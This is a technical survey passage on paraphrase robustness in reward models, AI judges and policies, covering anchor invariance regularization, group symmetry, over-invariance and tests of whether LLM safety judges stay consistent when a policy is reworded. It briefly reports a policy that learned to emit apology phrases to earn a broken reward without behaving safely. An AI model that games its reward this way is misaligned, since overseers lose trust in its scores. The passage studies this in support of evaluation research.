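The researchers also used the corrected reward models to label training data for language models. With GRM's labels, Llama-3-8B's length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval rose from 37.5% to 41.9% and its raw win rate from 47.5% to 50.1%, while its answers stayed about the same length. With the same labels, Gemma-2-9B's length-controlled win rate rose by less than half a point and its raw win rate fell slightly. The length penalty gave higher length-controlled win rates in all four combinations of reward model and language model, but it always lowered the raw win rate.

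### When one version has a more reliable score

A consistency penalty doesn't specify which value the versions should agree on, so it would be useless as the only training signal. An AI judge could bring it to zero by always answering "Yes". Adding a loss for accuracy rules out this solution, but a model can still reduce the penalty by getting worse on the version it handles well.

Wang, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Context-Invariant Safety Alignment for Large Language Models*, faced this problem when training a policy rather than a reward model. They wanted a language model to behave the same way however a user framed a request. For each underlying request, they wrote some prompts with checkable answers, such as multiple-choice questions, and some open-ended ones, including jailbreaks. A simple rule can reliably grade responses to the checkable prompts, but the open-ended ones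 need an AI judge, which the policy may learn to fool.

Let $J_c$ be the policy's average reward on prompts in format $c$. An existing method, V-REx, adds the variance of $J_c$ across formats to the loss. If the policy averages 0.9 on multiple-choice prompts and 0.5 on open-ended ones, the variance is 0.04. It falls to zero if the open-ended average rises to 0.9, but also if the multiple-choice average falls to 0.5. Only the main reward discourages the second outcome.

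Wang and colleagues' method, Anchor Invariance Regularization, makes the penalty one-sided:

$$\Omega = \sum_{c \neq a} \big(J_c - \text{sg}[J_a]\big)^2,$$

where $a$ is the checkable format, or anchor. The operator sg, for "stop-gradient", tells the training algorithm to treat the anchor's average as a fixed number. The penalty can then pull open-ended performance toward the anchor but can't pull the anchor down.

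Qwen-2.5-14B was trained with GRPO, a common reinforcement learning algorithm, on safety, moral and math questions. The table shows the share of requests for which the model answered every version correctly. The "new" prompts came from different models and procedures than the training prompts.

| Questions | GRPO alone | With V-REx | With anchor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | 71.2% | 35.4% | 84.6% |
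| Safety, new | 13.7% | 8.8% | 60.8% |
| Moral | 34.3% | 7.2% | 59.9% |
| Moral, new | 14.7% | 3.7% | 47.8% |
| Math | 64.6% | 60.7% | 63.7% |
| Math, new | 40.7% | 42.5% | 61.1% |

The symmetric penalty was meant to increase consistency, but it halved consistency on safety questions. It did little harm in math, where most prompts are checkable and one version is rarely much more reliable than another. All three methods used the same groups of prompts, so extra data can't explain the differences between their results.

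In another test, Wang and colleagues deliberately broke the reward for open-ended prompts by giving full marks to any answer containing a phrase such as "I am sorry". The policy trained with GRPO alone learned to produce the phrases without behaving safely. The anchored policy also earned the flawed reward, but it scored much higher with a stricter judge.

When an open-ended prompt gets a higher reward than the anchor, the method treats this as a sign that the judge is being fooled and discourages those answers, but the open-ended version may sometimes just be easier. The gain in math also did not hold with a different reinforcement learning algorithm, GSPO. There, adding the anchor lowered consistency on the new math prompts from 54.9% to 51.3%, though the gains on safety and moral questions remained large.

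The idea could also apply to reward models. Where a program can verify one version of an answer, the score for that version could serve as the fixed target for its paraphrases. Wu and colleagues' penalty has no fixed target, so training can move a good score for the original toward an unreliable score for a paraphrase.

### Invariance or extra data?

*Paraphrase Consensus Is Not Self-Consistency* (Li, Tan and colleagues, 2026) contains the clearest test of where such gains come from. The team studied OpenVLA, a model that turns camera images and a written instruction into a robot arm's movements. Its developers had trained it on exactly one instruction for each of the ten simulated tasks in a standard set. It succeeded in 85.6% of attempts with those instructions and 47.6% with paraphrases.

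Li and colleagues trained the model further on the same demonstrations, replacing the ten original instructions with 210 paraphrases. They trained a control copy for the same number of steps on the same demonstrations, but with the original instructions. They also tested both copies on phrasings that neither had been trained on, such as polite requests.

| Further training | Original instruction | Paraphrase | Unseen phrasing |
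|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85.6% | 47.6% | 57.6% |
| Original instructions | 82.8% | 50.8% | 56.4% |
| Paraphrased instructions | 81.6% | 83.6% | 83.6% |

More training on the original instructions barely helped, so the improvement must come from the variety of wording. The model also hadn't become robust by ignoring its instructions. When Li and colleagues gave it the instruction for a different task, it completed the task the scene was set up for in only 2.8% of attempts, compared with 2.4% before the extra training.

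They then added a consistency term, which penalizes differences between the model's choices under two wordings of the same instruction. It brought no measurable benefit beyond training on the paraphrases. This is less surprising given the algebra for Wu and colleagues' losses, which shows that training both versions toward the same target already penalizes the gap between them. The robot model had a correct movement to imitate for every wording, so the consistency term could add little. It might help more where correct labels are scarce or noisy, as they often are for reward models.

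One of the researchers judged that 32% of the paraphrases used in the evaluation changed the task, although a language model had approved them. Restricting the analysis to the other 68% didn't materially change the measured negative effect of a paraphrase.

A similar experiment on reward models would need at least four copies of the same starting model. The first would train longer on the original data, and the second on an equal amount of new preference data, as in He and colleagues' control. The third would train on paraphrases with the original labels, and the fourth on the same paraphrases with a consistency penalty added. If the third copy does better than the first two on kinds of rewrite that none of them were trained on, the improvement comes from variety of wording. Only a further improvement in the fourth copy would show that the penalty itself is useful.

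Wu and colleagues compared the third and fourth kinds of training but did not control for the amount of data. The two methods also differed in accuracy on the original pairs. Varying the penalty weight for one method and the number of paraphrases for the other would show which gives more robustness for the same loss of accuracy.

A fifth copy could test whether the pairing of texts matters. It would train with the same penalty, but on pairs of unrelated responses with the same rating. If it became just as robust to rewording, the penalty would be working by making scores less variable in general, not by teaching the model that two particular texts deserve the same score.

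All the copies would also need a counterpart to the wrong-instruction test. For a reward model, this could be a set of small edits that should change the score, such as a reversed negation or a wrong number. The damaging rewrites in PRM-BiasBench are similar.

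## Do rewrites of text form a symmetry?

A paraphrase penalty works on one pair of texts at a time, and someone has to decide for each pair that both deserve the same score. With images, researchers can sometimes build a classifier whose output provably never changes when a picture is rotated by a quarter turn, because quarter turns form a mathematical group. If harmless rewrites of text also formed a group, a developer could get the same guarantee for a reward model.

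### Groups and orbits

A group is a set of transformations that includes one that changes nothing and, for every transformation in the set, one that undoes it. Doing any two of the transformations in a row must also have the same effect as a single transformation in the set.

Reordering the options of a multiple-choice question meets all three conditions. Four options have 24 possible orders, a second reordering can always undo the first, and two reorderings in a row have the same effect as a single reordering. The 24 versions of the question make up its orbit.

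For AI judges, the simplest case is the order of two responses in a comparison. The group has two members, keeping the order and swapping it. Suppose a judge gives a response a 70% chance of winning when it comes first and 40% when it comes second. Averaging over the two orders gives 55%, whichever order the developer starts with.

In general, averaging a score $R$ over the orbit of a text $x$ gives

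$$\bar R(x) = \frac{1}{|G|}\sum_{g \in G} R(gx),$$

where $|G|$ is the number of transformations in the group $G$. Starting from another version, $hx$, gives the same average, because the texts $ghx$ are the same texts listed in a different order. This argument needs the group conditions. If some rewrites had no inverse or led outside the set, two starting points could produce two different lists of texts.

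Tahmasebi and Weber (2026), in *Test-Time Symmetrization*, reordered the answer options on 500 questions from ARC-Challenge. On 25.6% of the questions, at least one order changed Qwen2.5-7B's answer. Its accuracy rose from 91.8% with the original order to 94.6% with a vote over 16 orders. Before counting votes, the researchers had to convert each letter back into the option it stood for, because the correct letter depends on the order. When they skipped this step, accuracy fell to 24.4%, about what guessing would give. Mathematicians call an output equivariant if it changes in step with the input, as the letter should here. Invariance is the special case in which the output stays the same.

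### What a symmetry would provide

A model with a symmetry built in has fewer cases to learn. *Exact equivariance, kept through training, buys zero-shot generalisation across the symmetry group* (Wang, 2026) shows this for a model that predicts how a physical system changes. If the system and the model share a symmetry, the prediction error is exactly the same at every orientation, so fitting the model to a few orientations determines its behavior at all the others. A reward model with the 24 reorderings built in could learn from one version of a question what an ordinary model might have to learn from many.

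It would also come with a proof that covers every member of the orbit, whereas tests with paraphrases cover only the ones someone wrote. Both benefits depend on the symmetry being real. Wang's result requires the physical system to have the symmetry, and a reward model with a false symmetry would be guaranteed to repeat its mistake on every version of a text.

### Proposals for alignment

Some writers on LessWrong, a forum where people discuss risks from AI, hope to treat moral consistency as a kind of symmetry. If embezzlement is wrong when Alice does it, it is also wrong when Bob does it, so swapping the names in a story should not change the verdict. A model with this symmetry built in could learn a judgment from one case and apply it to every variant, while with ordinary human feedback, raters may have to cover the variants separately. Nobody has yet worked out how to build such a moral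 principle into a language model.

*Alignment from equivariance II*, a post, responds to two critics who objected that moral principles concern what a sentence means, but a language model may represent two similar wordings very differently. The post proposes a test in which someone asks a model "Should I do X?" in English, has the model translate the question into German, and asks it again in German. If the model answers "yes" and "ja", its judgment didn't depend on the language. For longer answers, the model also judges whether its two answers are fair translations of each other.

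This is a reasonable test of consistency, though it is weaker than a symmetry. One model does the answering, translating and checking, so it may miss its own mistranslations. Translation also has no exact inverse. Translating "you" into German requires choosing between the familiar "du" and the formal "Sie", and translating back into English loses that distinction. The post acknowledges that the people in charge must decide which differences are mere details in a given context.

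Another proposal borrows the idea of gauge symmetry from physics. Physicists can describe the same electromagnetic field in many mathematically different ways, and only the quantities on which all the descriptions agree are measurable. The proposal treats moral frameworks as different descriptions of this kind and looks for a reward that doesn't depend on which framework one adopts. In its simplest form, it gives every text $x$ a moral value $\phi(x)$ that minimizes

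$$\int \Big[\tfrac{1}{2}|\nabla\phi(x)|^2 + V(\phi(x))\Big]\,dx.$$

The first term penalizes large differences in value between texts with similar meanings, and $V$ contains the moral principles. The hope is that such a reward would still work in situations unlike any in the training data, where an average of human ratings might fail.

The author concedes that the proposal names no particular group and that no experiment can reveal the right moral symmetries. Moral frameworks may also be too different to translate into one another, and the author would treat that failure as a warning about the reward. The first term also needs a measure of distance between meanings, which is exactly what is in dispute. It would also discourage some distinctions that morality requires, such as the one between "She took the car with his permission" and "She took the car without his permission", which are nearly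 the same sentence.

### The theory behind PRISM

PRISM is the most developed attempt to apply group theory to reward models. Ye and colleagues treat a response as an underlying intent transformed by a series of "shortcut" operations, such as making the text longer or its tone more positive. They assume that these operations form a compact group, which roughly means that the group is bounded, so one can average over it with equal weight everywhere.

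They start with a kernel $\kappa$, a function that measures how similar two responses are, and average it over all transformations of both:

$$K(y_1, y_2) = \int_G\int_G \kappa(gy_1, g'y_2)\,d\mu(g)\,d\mu(g'),$$

where $\mu$ is the equal weighting. The result compares two orbits instead of two texts, so lengthening either response leaves $K$ unchanged. Nobody can compute this integral directly. Ye and colleagues therefore prove that a random sample of transformations and reference vectors gives a good approximation.

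The assumption about the group is doubtful. Shortening a response usually deletes information that later lengthening can't recover, as when GPT-4o cut a list of five songs and then failed to restore them. Lengthening also has no natural limit, and infinitely many lengths can't all be given equal weight. A cap on length wouldn't solve this, because lengthening a response already at the cap would take it outside the allowed set.

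### What PRISM computes

The implementation never transforms a response. It measures attributes of the two responses in a preference pair and computes

$$K = \sum_j \alpha_j \exp\!\left(-\frac{(\Phi_j(y_w) - \Phi_j(y_l))^2}{\omega_j^2}\right).$$

Here $y_w$ is the preferred response and $y_l$ is the rejected one. The function $\Phi_j$ measures attribute $j$, $\omega_j$ sets how quickly similarity falls with distance, and the weights $\alpha_j$ sum to 1. The attributes include the number of characters, lexical diversity (the share of words that are distinct), and GPT-4o's ratings of qualities such as sycophancy and creativity.

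This kernel equals 1 when the two responses match on every attribute and falls toward 0 as they differ, so lengthening one response changes its value. The kernel in the theory does not change with length, so the theorems about it lend little support to a reward model trained with the implemented kernel.

The training loss is

$$L = -\log\sigma(r_w - r_l - \lambda_1 K) + \lambda_2 \sum_j \text{corr}(r, \Phi_j)^2.$$

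The first term is the Bradley-Terry loss, with a small margin subtracted from the score difference when the two responses match on the attributes. This makes sense because length can't explain a preference between two responses of the same length, so such pairs are more informative. But $\lambda_1$ is never higher than 0.1. For a pair with a score difference of 1, the largest possible margin raises the loss from 0.31 to 0.34 and the gradient by about 7%.

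The second term, which probably matters more, penalizes correlation between the rewards in a batch and each attribute. Ye and colleagues include helpfulness among the attributes that GPT-4o rates. If the penalty covers helpfulness, as their description implies, training discourages a correlation that the reward should have.

### PRISM's results

On RewardBench, PRISM scored 87.8%, compared with 87.0% for the best of the other methods that Ye and colleagues list and 84.7% for an ordinary reward model of the same size. The paper also gives the ordinary model's score as 83.6%, but that model's four category scores average 84.7%. On RM-Bench, PRISM had the highest average of the models listed, at 71.0%, though the breakdown by difficulty is less favorable.

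| Reward model | Easy | Normal | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM | 90.6% | 76.3% | 46.9% |
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 89.0% | 74.7% | 46.6% |
| URM-LLaMa-3.1-8B | 84.0% | 73.2% | 53.0% |

A method for ignoring style should help most on the hard comparisons, in which the wrong answer has the more elaborate style. PRISM did slightly worse than chance on them, and worse than several older models.

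Ye and colleagues also report that PRISM's scores on RM-Bench have almost no correlation with length, tone or sycophancy, whereas an ordinary reward model's scores correlate strongly with length. PRISM's low correlations are compatible with the 44-point gap between easy and hard comparisons because they pool responses to all prompts. A reward model can favor the longer response to each prompt and still show no overall correlation with length if its scores tend to be lower on prompts that call for long answers. RM-Bench also varies Markdown formatting, which wasn't among PRISM's attributes.

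PRISM's downstream results are more encouraging. Language models that used it to choose among eight responses, or to label their training data, won more comparisons on AlpacaEval than those that used an ordinary reward model or either of two earlier methods of correcting bias. Their answers also stayed moderate in length. PRISM may well be a useful penalty on several attributes at once, but these results are not evidence that changes of length and tone form a group.

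### Can a paraphrase be undone?

In *Markovian Generation Chains in Large Language Models*, Geng, Mohamed and colleagues (2026) had language models rephrase a sentence, then rephrase each result in turn, for 50 rounds. Two of the chains started from "We begin with a prologue", and the models always chose the most likely next word. Every version ended in "with a prologue", so the table shows only the words before that.

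| Round | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (original) | We begin | We begin |
| 1 | We start | The story commences |
| 2 | We begin | The narrative begins |
| 3 | We start | The story commences |

Applying Qwen's rewrite twice returns the original, at least for this sentence. Llama's rewrite turns both "We begin with a prologue" and "The narrative begins with a prologue" into "The story commences with a prologue", so the original can't be recovered from the output alone.

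If a rewrite is reversible, the first text to repeat in a chain must be the original. For example, if rounds 1 and 3 were identical, undoing one step from each would make rounds 0 and 2 identical too, so the original would already have returned in round 2. In Llama's chain, round 3 repeats round 1 but the original never returns, so Llama's rewrite is not reversible.

When Geng and colleagues let the models choose words at random in proportion to their probability, the chains produced many more distinct sentences. The rewrite is then a Markov kernel, which assigns each text a probability distribution over possible outputs. Such kernels can lose information about where a text came from but can't create it. If $X$ and $Y$ are two distributions over source texts and $P$ is the rewriting step, then

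$$D_{\text{KL}}(XP \,\|\, YP) \le D_{\text{KL}}(X \,\|\, Y),$$

so rewriting never makes the two sources easier to tell apart. A reversible rewrite would keep the two sides equal.

Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling Attractor Cycles in Large Language Models*, found that chains of paraphrases tend to settle into two alternating forms. They ran 15 rounds and scored each text's similarity to the one two rounds earlier, with 1 meaning identical. The average was 0.60 for Llama-3-70B and 0.83 for GPT-4o-mini. The pattern persisted when they switched between four models or four prompts during a chain.

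They also measured how hard it was for the model to reconstruct each text from its paraphrase. This was difficult in the first rounds and became easy once the chain had settled. Wang and colleagues call paraphrasing "invertible", but they mean only that a text is a valid paraphrase of its own paraphrase. A group also requires a rewrite that reliably returns the original. The paraphrase chains come close to this only after the first few rounds have discarded much of the original wording, which is what matters in a human-written response.

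### Small changes that add up

A group must also be closed, meaning that combining two allowed rewrites gives another allowed rewrite. Suppose a rewrite is allowed if it preserves the deserved score 95% of the time. If ten rewrites in a row each have an independent 5% chance of changing the score, and no later change repairs an earlier one, the combined rewrite preserves it with probability $0.95^{10}$, or about 60%. That is below 95%, so the set of allowed rewrites is not closed.

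Real chains may do better than this, because paraphrases that have settled into a cycle stop drifting. How much they lose also depends on what the text is used for. *Systematic Evaluation of the Quality of Synthetic Clinical Notes Rephrased by LLMs* (2026) had a language model rephrase medical notes five times in succession, then trained other models on the results. Those models' predictions of hospital readmission stayed about as accurate after every round, but their assignment of diagnosis codes got steadily worse, sometimes by a large margin, because the rephrased notes lacked fine clinical detail.

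Checks that work on single rewrites may not work on combinations either. Kaliutau (2026), in *Same Change, Different Meaning*, planted one change of modality, frequency or precision in texts on 80 scientific topics. Four AI judges assessed the change by itself, and then the same changed sentence inside a broader rewrite. The broader rewrite raised the rate at which they wrongly approved the change by 23 to 60 percentage points. A short checklist lowered the rate by 24 to 76 points. Only three of the eight comparisons met Kaliutau's preset standards for coverage and controls, but the results of all eight were in the same direction.

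The members of an orbit are also all equivalent to one another. If A and B are in the same orbit, and B and C are too, then so are A and C. This property, called transitivity, holds for exact sameness of truth conditions but fails for "close enough in meaning". Consider this chain:

1. The treatment almost always works.
2. The treatment usually works.
3. The treatment often works.
4. The treatment sometimes works.

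A tolerant reader might accept each step, but nobody should accept the last sentence as a paraphrase of the first.

Thresholds on embedding similarity fail in the same way. A cosine of 0.95 corresponds to an angle of about 18 degrees, so five rewrites in the same direction can add up to 91 degrees. Each text would pass the check against the one before it, but the first and last would have a similarity of about zero.

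A scorer that must give exactly equal scores to neighbors has to give all four sentences the same score, because equality is transitive even when closeness of meaning isn't. If the first sentence belongs in an accurate summary of a medical trial, but a judge must fail the last, the judge's verdict has to change somewhere along the chain. A good judge will therefore have a flip rate above zero on some pairs that look like harmless paraphrases.

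### Exact rewrites compared with paraphrases

Tahmasebi and Weber's main experiments show how much it helps when the transformations actually form a group. They gave language models a list of a graph's nodes and edges and asked questions such as how many edges it had. Renumbering the nodes or reordering the edges doesn't change the answer. A graph with 20 nodes can be numbered in about $2 \times 10^{18}$ ways, too many to average over the whole orbit.

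A random sample is enough. Measure the error of a sampled average by its distance from the full average, relative to how far the answer for a single version typically is from it. With probability at least $1-\delta$, a sample of $m$ rewrites has an error of at most

$$\frac{8}{3}\sqrt{\frac{\log(|G|/\delta)}{m}}.$$

Because of the logarithm, the required sample grows slowly with the size of the group. With $\delta = 0.05$, guaranteeing an error of at most one half takes 176 rewrites for the 24 orders of four options and about 1,290 for the numberings of 20 nodes. The first figure exceeds the number of orders, so it is useless in practice, but the second is a tiny fraction of the group. The measured errors were roughly $1/\sqrt{m}$, much smaller than the bound, so four rewrites were enough to reach one half. The same random sample works for every model and every method of combining answers.

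On graphs with 24 nodes, Qwen2.5-7B counted the edges correctly 42% of the time with a single answer. Voting over 16 answers to the original version raised accuracy to 81%, and voting over one answer to each of 16 rewrites raised it to 92%. Repeating the same version reduces random variation but doesn't show how the model answers the other versions.

Symmetry doesn't make an answer correct, though. When asked whether a graph with eight nodes contained a cycle, the models tended to answer "yes" however the graph was written. Voting over rewrites lowered Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy from 76% to 65%. A reward model that overvalues length in every paraphrase would keep that bias after its scores were averaged.

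The researchers then replaced the exact group with paraphrases. Phi-4-mini wrote 24 rewordings of each graph's description. A second call to a language model extracted the edges from each rewording, and the researchers kept only the rewordings with exactly the right edges. They estimate the drift from the rejected share, which was about 12% for graphs with 12 nodes and 33% for graphs with 24 nodes. They also say that 14 of 24 rewordings passed for the larger graphs, which would make the drift 42%. Either figure may be too high, because a mistake in extracting the edges counts as drift.

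The paper gives two pairs of accuracies for counting edges in the larger graphs, and they measure different things.

| Measure | Exact rewrites | Paraphrases |
|---|---|---|
| Vote over 16 answers | 92% | 74% |
| "Orbit average", apparently a vote over all answers to all versions | 100% | 87% |

The first row compares different sets of graphs, since 22 of the 100 dropped out of the paraphrase test. The second row uses the same graphs for both, so it is the fairer comparison. Tahmasebi and Weber attribute the gap to drift and to reworded descriptions being harder to read. The difficulty of reading seems more important, since they had already removed the rewordings with wrong edges.

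Paraphrases still helped in some cases. On graphs with 12 nodes, voting over paraphrases was 9.8 points more accurate than voting over repeated answers to one version. On the larger graphs, the gain was 6.5 points and not statistically significant. When Qwen2.5-7B paraphrased the descriptions itself, many of the paraphrases left after filtering were near duplicates, and the gain was only 0.7 points. A developer who averages a reward over paraphrases would face the same problems, usually without a program that can reject bad paraphrases.

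### The cost of a false symmetry

Suppose two texts deserve scores of 0.8 and 0.2, but a reward model has to give both the same score $s$. Its average squared error is

$$\frac{(0.8-s)^2 + (0.2-s)^2}{2},$$

which is smallest at $s = 0.5$, where it equals 0.09. More data and a larger model can't reduce it further. For a longer list of texts, the minimum is the variance of the scores they deserve. Researchers who study symmetric networks call this situation incorrect equivariance, because the imposed symmetry contradicts the right answers.

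Enforcing a false symmetry can still reduce the average squared error. Suppose the correct scores are 0.8 and 0.2 in 5% of pairs, and equal in the other 95%. Averaging the model's two scores in every pair then adds $0.05 \times 0.09 = 0.0045$ to the average squared error. But it also halves the variance of the model's random errors, if the errors on the two texts are independent. Averaging therefore lowers the squared error overall when the variance before averaging exceeds 0.009, which corresponds to a typical error of about 0.095 per text.

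This calculation assumes that the bad pairs occur at a fixed rate, which isn't true in reinforcement learning. The text that deserves 0.2 now scores 0.5, so training encourages the policy to produce more texts like it.

Forcing equal outputs can be costly even when both versions deserve the same score, if one contains more evidence about what that score should be. Karim and Chlon (2026), in *Robot World Models Are Not Invariant to How the Actions Are Written*, prove a general result about this. Let $L_v$ be the lowest loss that a model could achieve using version $v$ alone. A model that must give the same output for every version has a loss of at least

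$$L_{\text{inv}} \ge \max_v L_v.$$

A grader that must give the same score to every version of a text can do no better than the least informative version allows. For example, a full proof and a one-line answer may reach the same conclusion, and the grader may be meant to score only whether that conclusion is correct. If it has to give both texts the same score, it can't use the steps of the proof to check the conclusion.

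Karim and Chlon test for this problem before imposing a symmetry. Of the four robot transformations they considered, three failed. One of these was switching between two cameras, which failed because one camera was much more informative than the other. The fourth transformation passed. It changes whether a command specifies the robot's movement as a target position or as an offset from the current position. Each form can be recovered almost perfectly from the other when the current position is known, but much less well from the command alone. Equivalence between texts can also depend on context. "Yes" and "Yes, Paris is the capital of France" carry the same information after the question "Is Paris the capital of France?" but very different information without it, so a check for equivalence should include the prompt.

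### Where exact symmetry holds, and what can replace it

Some of the material that scorers assess does have exact symmetries. Swapping the two responses in a comparison is one, and reordering multiple-choice options is another, unless an option is something like "Both A and B". In formal mathematics, "for every $x$, $x^2 \ge 0$" and "for every $y$, $y^2 \ge 0$" are the same statement, and swapping the two sides of an equation is its own inverse. Renaming variables consistently leaves a program's behavior unchanged, provided the new names don't clash with existing ones. It may still make the program harder to read, so a readability scorer should respond to it.

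Artificial languages can have exact symmetries too. In *Equivariant Transduction through Invariant Alignment*, White and Cotterell built a network with a group structure for SCAN, a set of simple commands that a model translates into actions. It outperformed earlier networks of this kind. Exchanging "jump" and "run" in a SCAN command exchanges the corresponding actions and changes nothing else. English verbs are less interchangeable. For example, "run" can take "a company" as its object, but "jump" can't.

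When the group is exact, training on random members of the orbit can be enough to make a model invariant. Tahmasebi and Weber trained a small network to count edges in graphs written in one standard format. It was perfect on that format and 85% accurate on random rewrites. A copy trained on random rewrites gave the same answer for every version of a graph, without any averaging.

A developer can also avoid the need for a group by converting every text to a standard form before scoring it, for example by removing repeated spaces and replacing curly quotation marks with straight ones. This conversion is irreversible, but any two texts with the same standard form always get the same score. The developer only has to be sure that whatever the conversion removes is irrelevant. That is easy to decide for repeated spaces in an essay, but nobody has a standard form for the meaning of a paragraph.

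Penalties are a weaker option. Ali, Liò and Vicary (2025), in *Parameter-free approximate equivariance for tasks with finite group symmetry*, add a term to the loss that encourages a network to be equivariant under a finite group without forcing it to be. The group in their work is exact, and only the network's equivariance is approximate. Paraphrases are only approximate symmetries, so exact equivariance to them would be a mistake.

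Karim and Chlon's experiments suggest that such a penalty can make a model more consistent in the worst case, even if it adds little accuracy. Their robot model chose the right action 15% of the time when commands came in a form it hadn't been trained on. Training on both forms raised this to 40%, and adding a penalty for disagreement raised it only to 41%. But with the penalty, the lowest similarity between the model's predictions for the two forms rose from 0.78 to 0.995, where 1 means that they point in the same direction. The penalty also lowered accuracy on the original form by about three points.

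For ordinary prose, the most defensible requirement is a limit on how far a score may move under one rewrite:

$$|R(x) - R(T(x))| \le \varepsilon.$$

Unlike exact equality, this tolerance lets scores change along a chain of near-paraphrases. With $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the score can change by up to 0.3 over the three steps from "almost always works" to "sometimes works."

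## When should wording change the score?

If a test only limits how much scores may change under harmless rewrites, a scorer that gives every text the same score will always pass. Such a test can't detect over-invariance, which is the failure to respond to a change that should alter the score.

A test therefore also needs changes that should reverse the verdict. Let $f$ again be the flip rate on valid rewrites, and let $g$ be the flip rate on these changes. A judge that ignores its input has $f = g = 0$, and one that tosses a coin has $f = g = 50\%$. The difference $g - f$ is zero for both judges and 100 percentage points for a perfect one.

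### How training for robustness can cause over-invariance

The concern comes from research on image classifiers. *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability* (Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues, 2018) calls a change to an image "semantic" if it alters the correct label and "nuisance" if it doesn't. Most earlier work had looked for tiny nuisance changes that altered a classifier's output. Jacobsen and colleagues looked instead for semantic changes that left the output unchanged, and found that they could replace almost all of a picture's content without changing the classifier's probabilities for any of the 1,000 categories. They attributed this to the usual training objective, which rewards a classifier for finding enough evidence to predict the label but not for using all of it.

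*Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues, 2019) then reported that training against nuisance changes made this problem worse. *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues, 2020) explained why. Such training requires the same output for every image within some distance of the original, but simple measures of distance don't match what people see. Changing 20 pixels can turn a handwritten 3 into a 5, while many harmless changes alter far more. A small permitted distance therefore leaves the classifier sensitive to harmless changes, but a distance large enough to cover them also covers the 5, so the training requires the classifier to label it a 3.

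A proof showed that one digit classifier would keep its correct label for 87% of test images under any change within a set limit. Tramèr and colleagues altered 50 images by hand within that limit and asked people to label the results. The classifier agreed with the people on only 12% of the altered images. The proof was valid, but the guarantee was useful only if no change within the limit could turn one digit into another.

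Tramèr and colleagues proved that finding a distance measure that solves the problem is as hard as the original task. If images of the same digit were always closer to each other than to images of any other digit, one labeled example of each digit would be enough to classify every image, because a new image would always be closest to the example of its own digit. Similar reasoning applies to checks on rewrites. A program that could always tell whether two answers to a question deserve the same score could score every answer perfectly, given one reference answer for each possible score.

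In *Balanced Adversarial Training*, Chen, Ji and Evans (2022) found the same trade-off in text. They called a model "fickle" if replacing words with synonyms changed its output, and "obstinate" if replacing a word with its opposite left it unchanged. They trained BERT, an early language model, to judge whether one sentence follows from another, then attacked it with both kinds of replacement.

| Training | Accuracy | Successful synonym attacks | Successful antonym attacks |
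|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 84.0% | 36.6% | 57.5% |
| With random synonym swaps | 83.8% | 10.6% | 63.3% |
| Balanced | 84.7% | 25.7% | 34.3% |

Training on synonym swaps made the model less likely to change its answer when the meaning stayed the same, but more likely to keep its answer when the meaning changed. Its accuracy on ordinary sentences barely reflected either change. Poor synonyms may have contributed, since a program chose them by the similarity of their embeddings. One attack turned "have continued to operate" into "have incessant to operate". The antonym figures probably overstate the problem, since an antonym doesn't always change the correct answer.

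The balanced method moves the model's internal representations of synonymous sentences closer together and pushes apart those of sentences with antonyms. It reduced both errors compared with ordinary training, but lost more than half of the protection against synonym attacks. Crome's quality-changing pairs serve a similar purpose for reward models.

### Testing safety judges in both directions

*Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* tests judges that read a record of an AI agent's actions and a written safety policy, then answer "safe" or "unsafe". The paper keeps the record fixed and changes the policy, sometimes only in wording and sometimes in substance.

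The equivalent rewrites changed sentence structure, replaced words with synonyms, or moved exceptions to the front. Three annotators compared each one with the original on six points:

- how strongly it forbids something
- which behavior it covers
- its exceptions
- who has to justify an action
- the default verdict when the evidence is unclear
- how serious a risk has to be.

A rewrite qualified only if all three annotators found all six points unchanged. On the first attempt, 97% qualified, and the researchers regenerated the rest until they also qualified.

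For changes in substance, the researchers wrote a strict and a lenient policy covering the same risks. Under the strict policy, sharing user data is unsafe unless the user explicitly authorized that exact recipient. Under the lenient policy, sharing is unsafe if clear evidence shows that the user did not authorize the recipient, or if sharing causes significant harm.

They also separated clear cases from ambiguous ones. Each record in one of their benchmarks has two human labels, one by a strict standard and one by a lenient standard. A case is clear if the two labels agree and ambiguous if they differ.

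In the table, "excess" means flips above the rate for identical reruns. The last column gives the share of each judge's flips that occurred on clear cases under equivalent rewrites.

| Judge | Excess, all equivalent rewrites | Excess, moved exceptions | Flips, strict to lenient | Share on clear cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 1.1% | 2.7% | 61.5% | 18% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 3.6% | 6.4% | 32.0% | 31% |
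| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 3.5% | 9.1% | 70.5% | 43% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 7.6% | 6.6% | 35.0% | 29% |
| GPT-5.6-sol | −0.8% | −0.8% | 59.0% | 31% |

The researchers emphasize DeepSeek's 9.1%, although Gemini reached 10.4% when only the sentence structure changed. When the policy changed from strict to lenient, all but one of the flipped verdicts went from unsafe to safe, so the judges do respond to what the policy requires. GPT-5.6-sol, the only frontier-scale judge, had the best combination of results, with no excess flips under any kind of equivalent rewrite and a strong response to the lenient policy.

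The annotators may have been too willing to accept moved exceptions as meaning-preserving. In the researchers' example, the original rule is "The agent must not share private information without verified authorization." Under the rewrite, sharing without authorization is a violation, but with authorization "sharing of private information is acceptable." The original doesn't make all authorized sharing acceptable, and such sharing could still assist a fraud. Some of the flips under moved exceptions may therefore be reasonable responses to a change in the rule.

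The share of flips on clear cases is also a poor measure of sensitivity to wording, because it includes random variation and depends on the mix of cases. For Claude and DeepSeek, two thirds of the cases with both labels were clear and three of the five kinds of rewrite were equivalent, so 40% of flips would have fallen on clear cases under equivalent rewrites if they had been spread evenly. The researchers treat GPT-5.6-sol's 31% as a remaining failure, but its verdicts changed no more often under equivalent rewrites than under identical reruns, so random variation could explain all of those flips. The excess flip rate on clear cases alone is better evidence. It was between 2.7% and 6.5% for the four smaller judges, and statistically significant for each.

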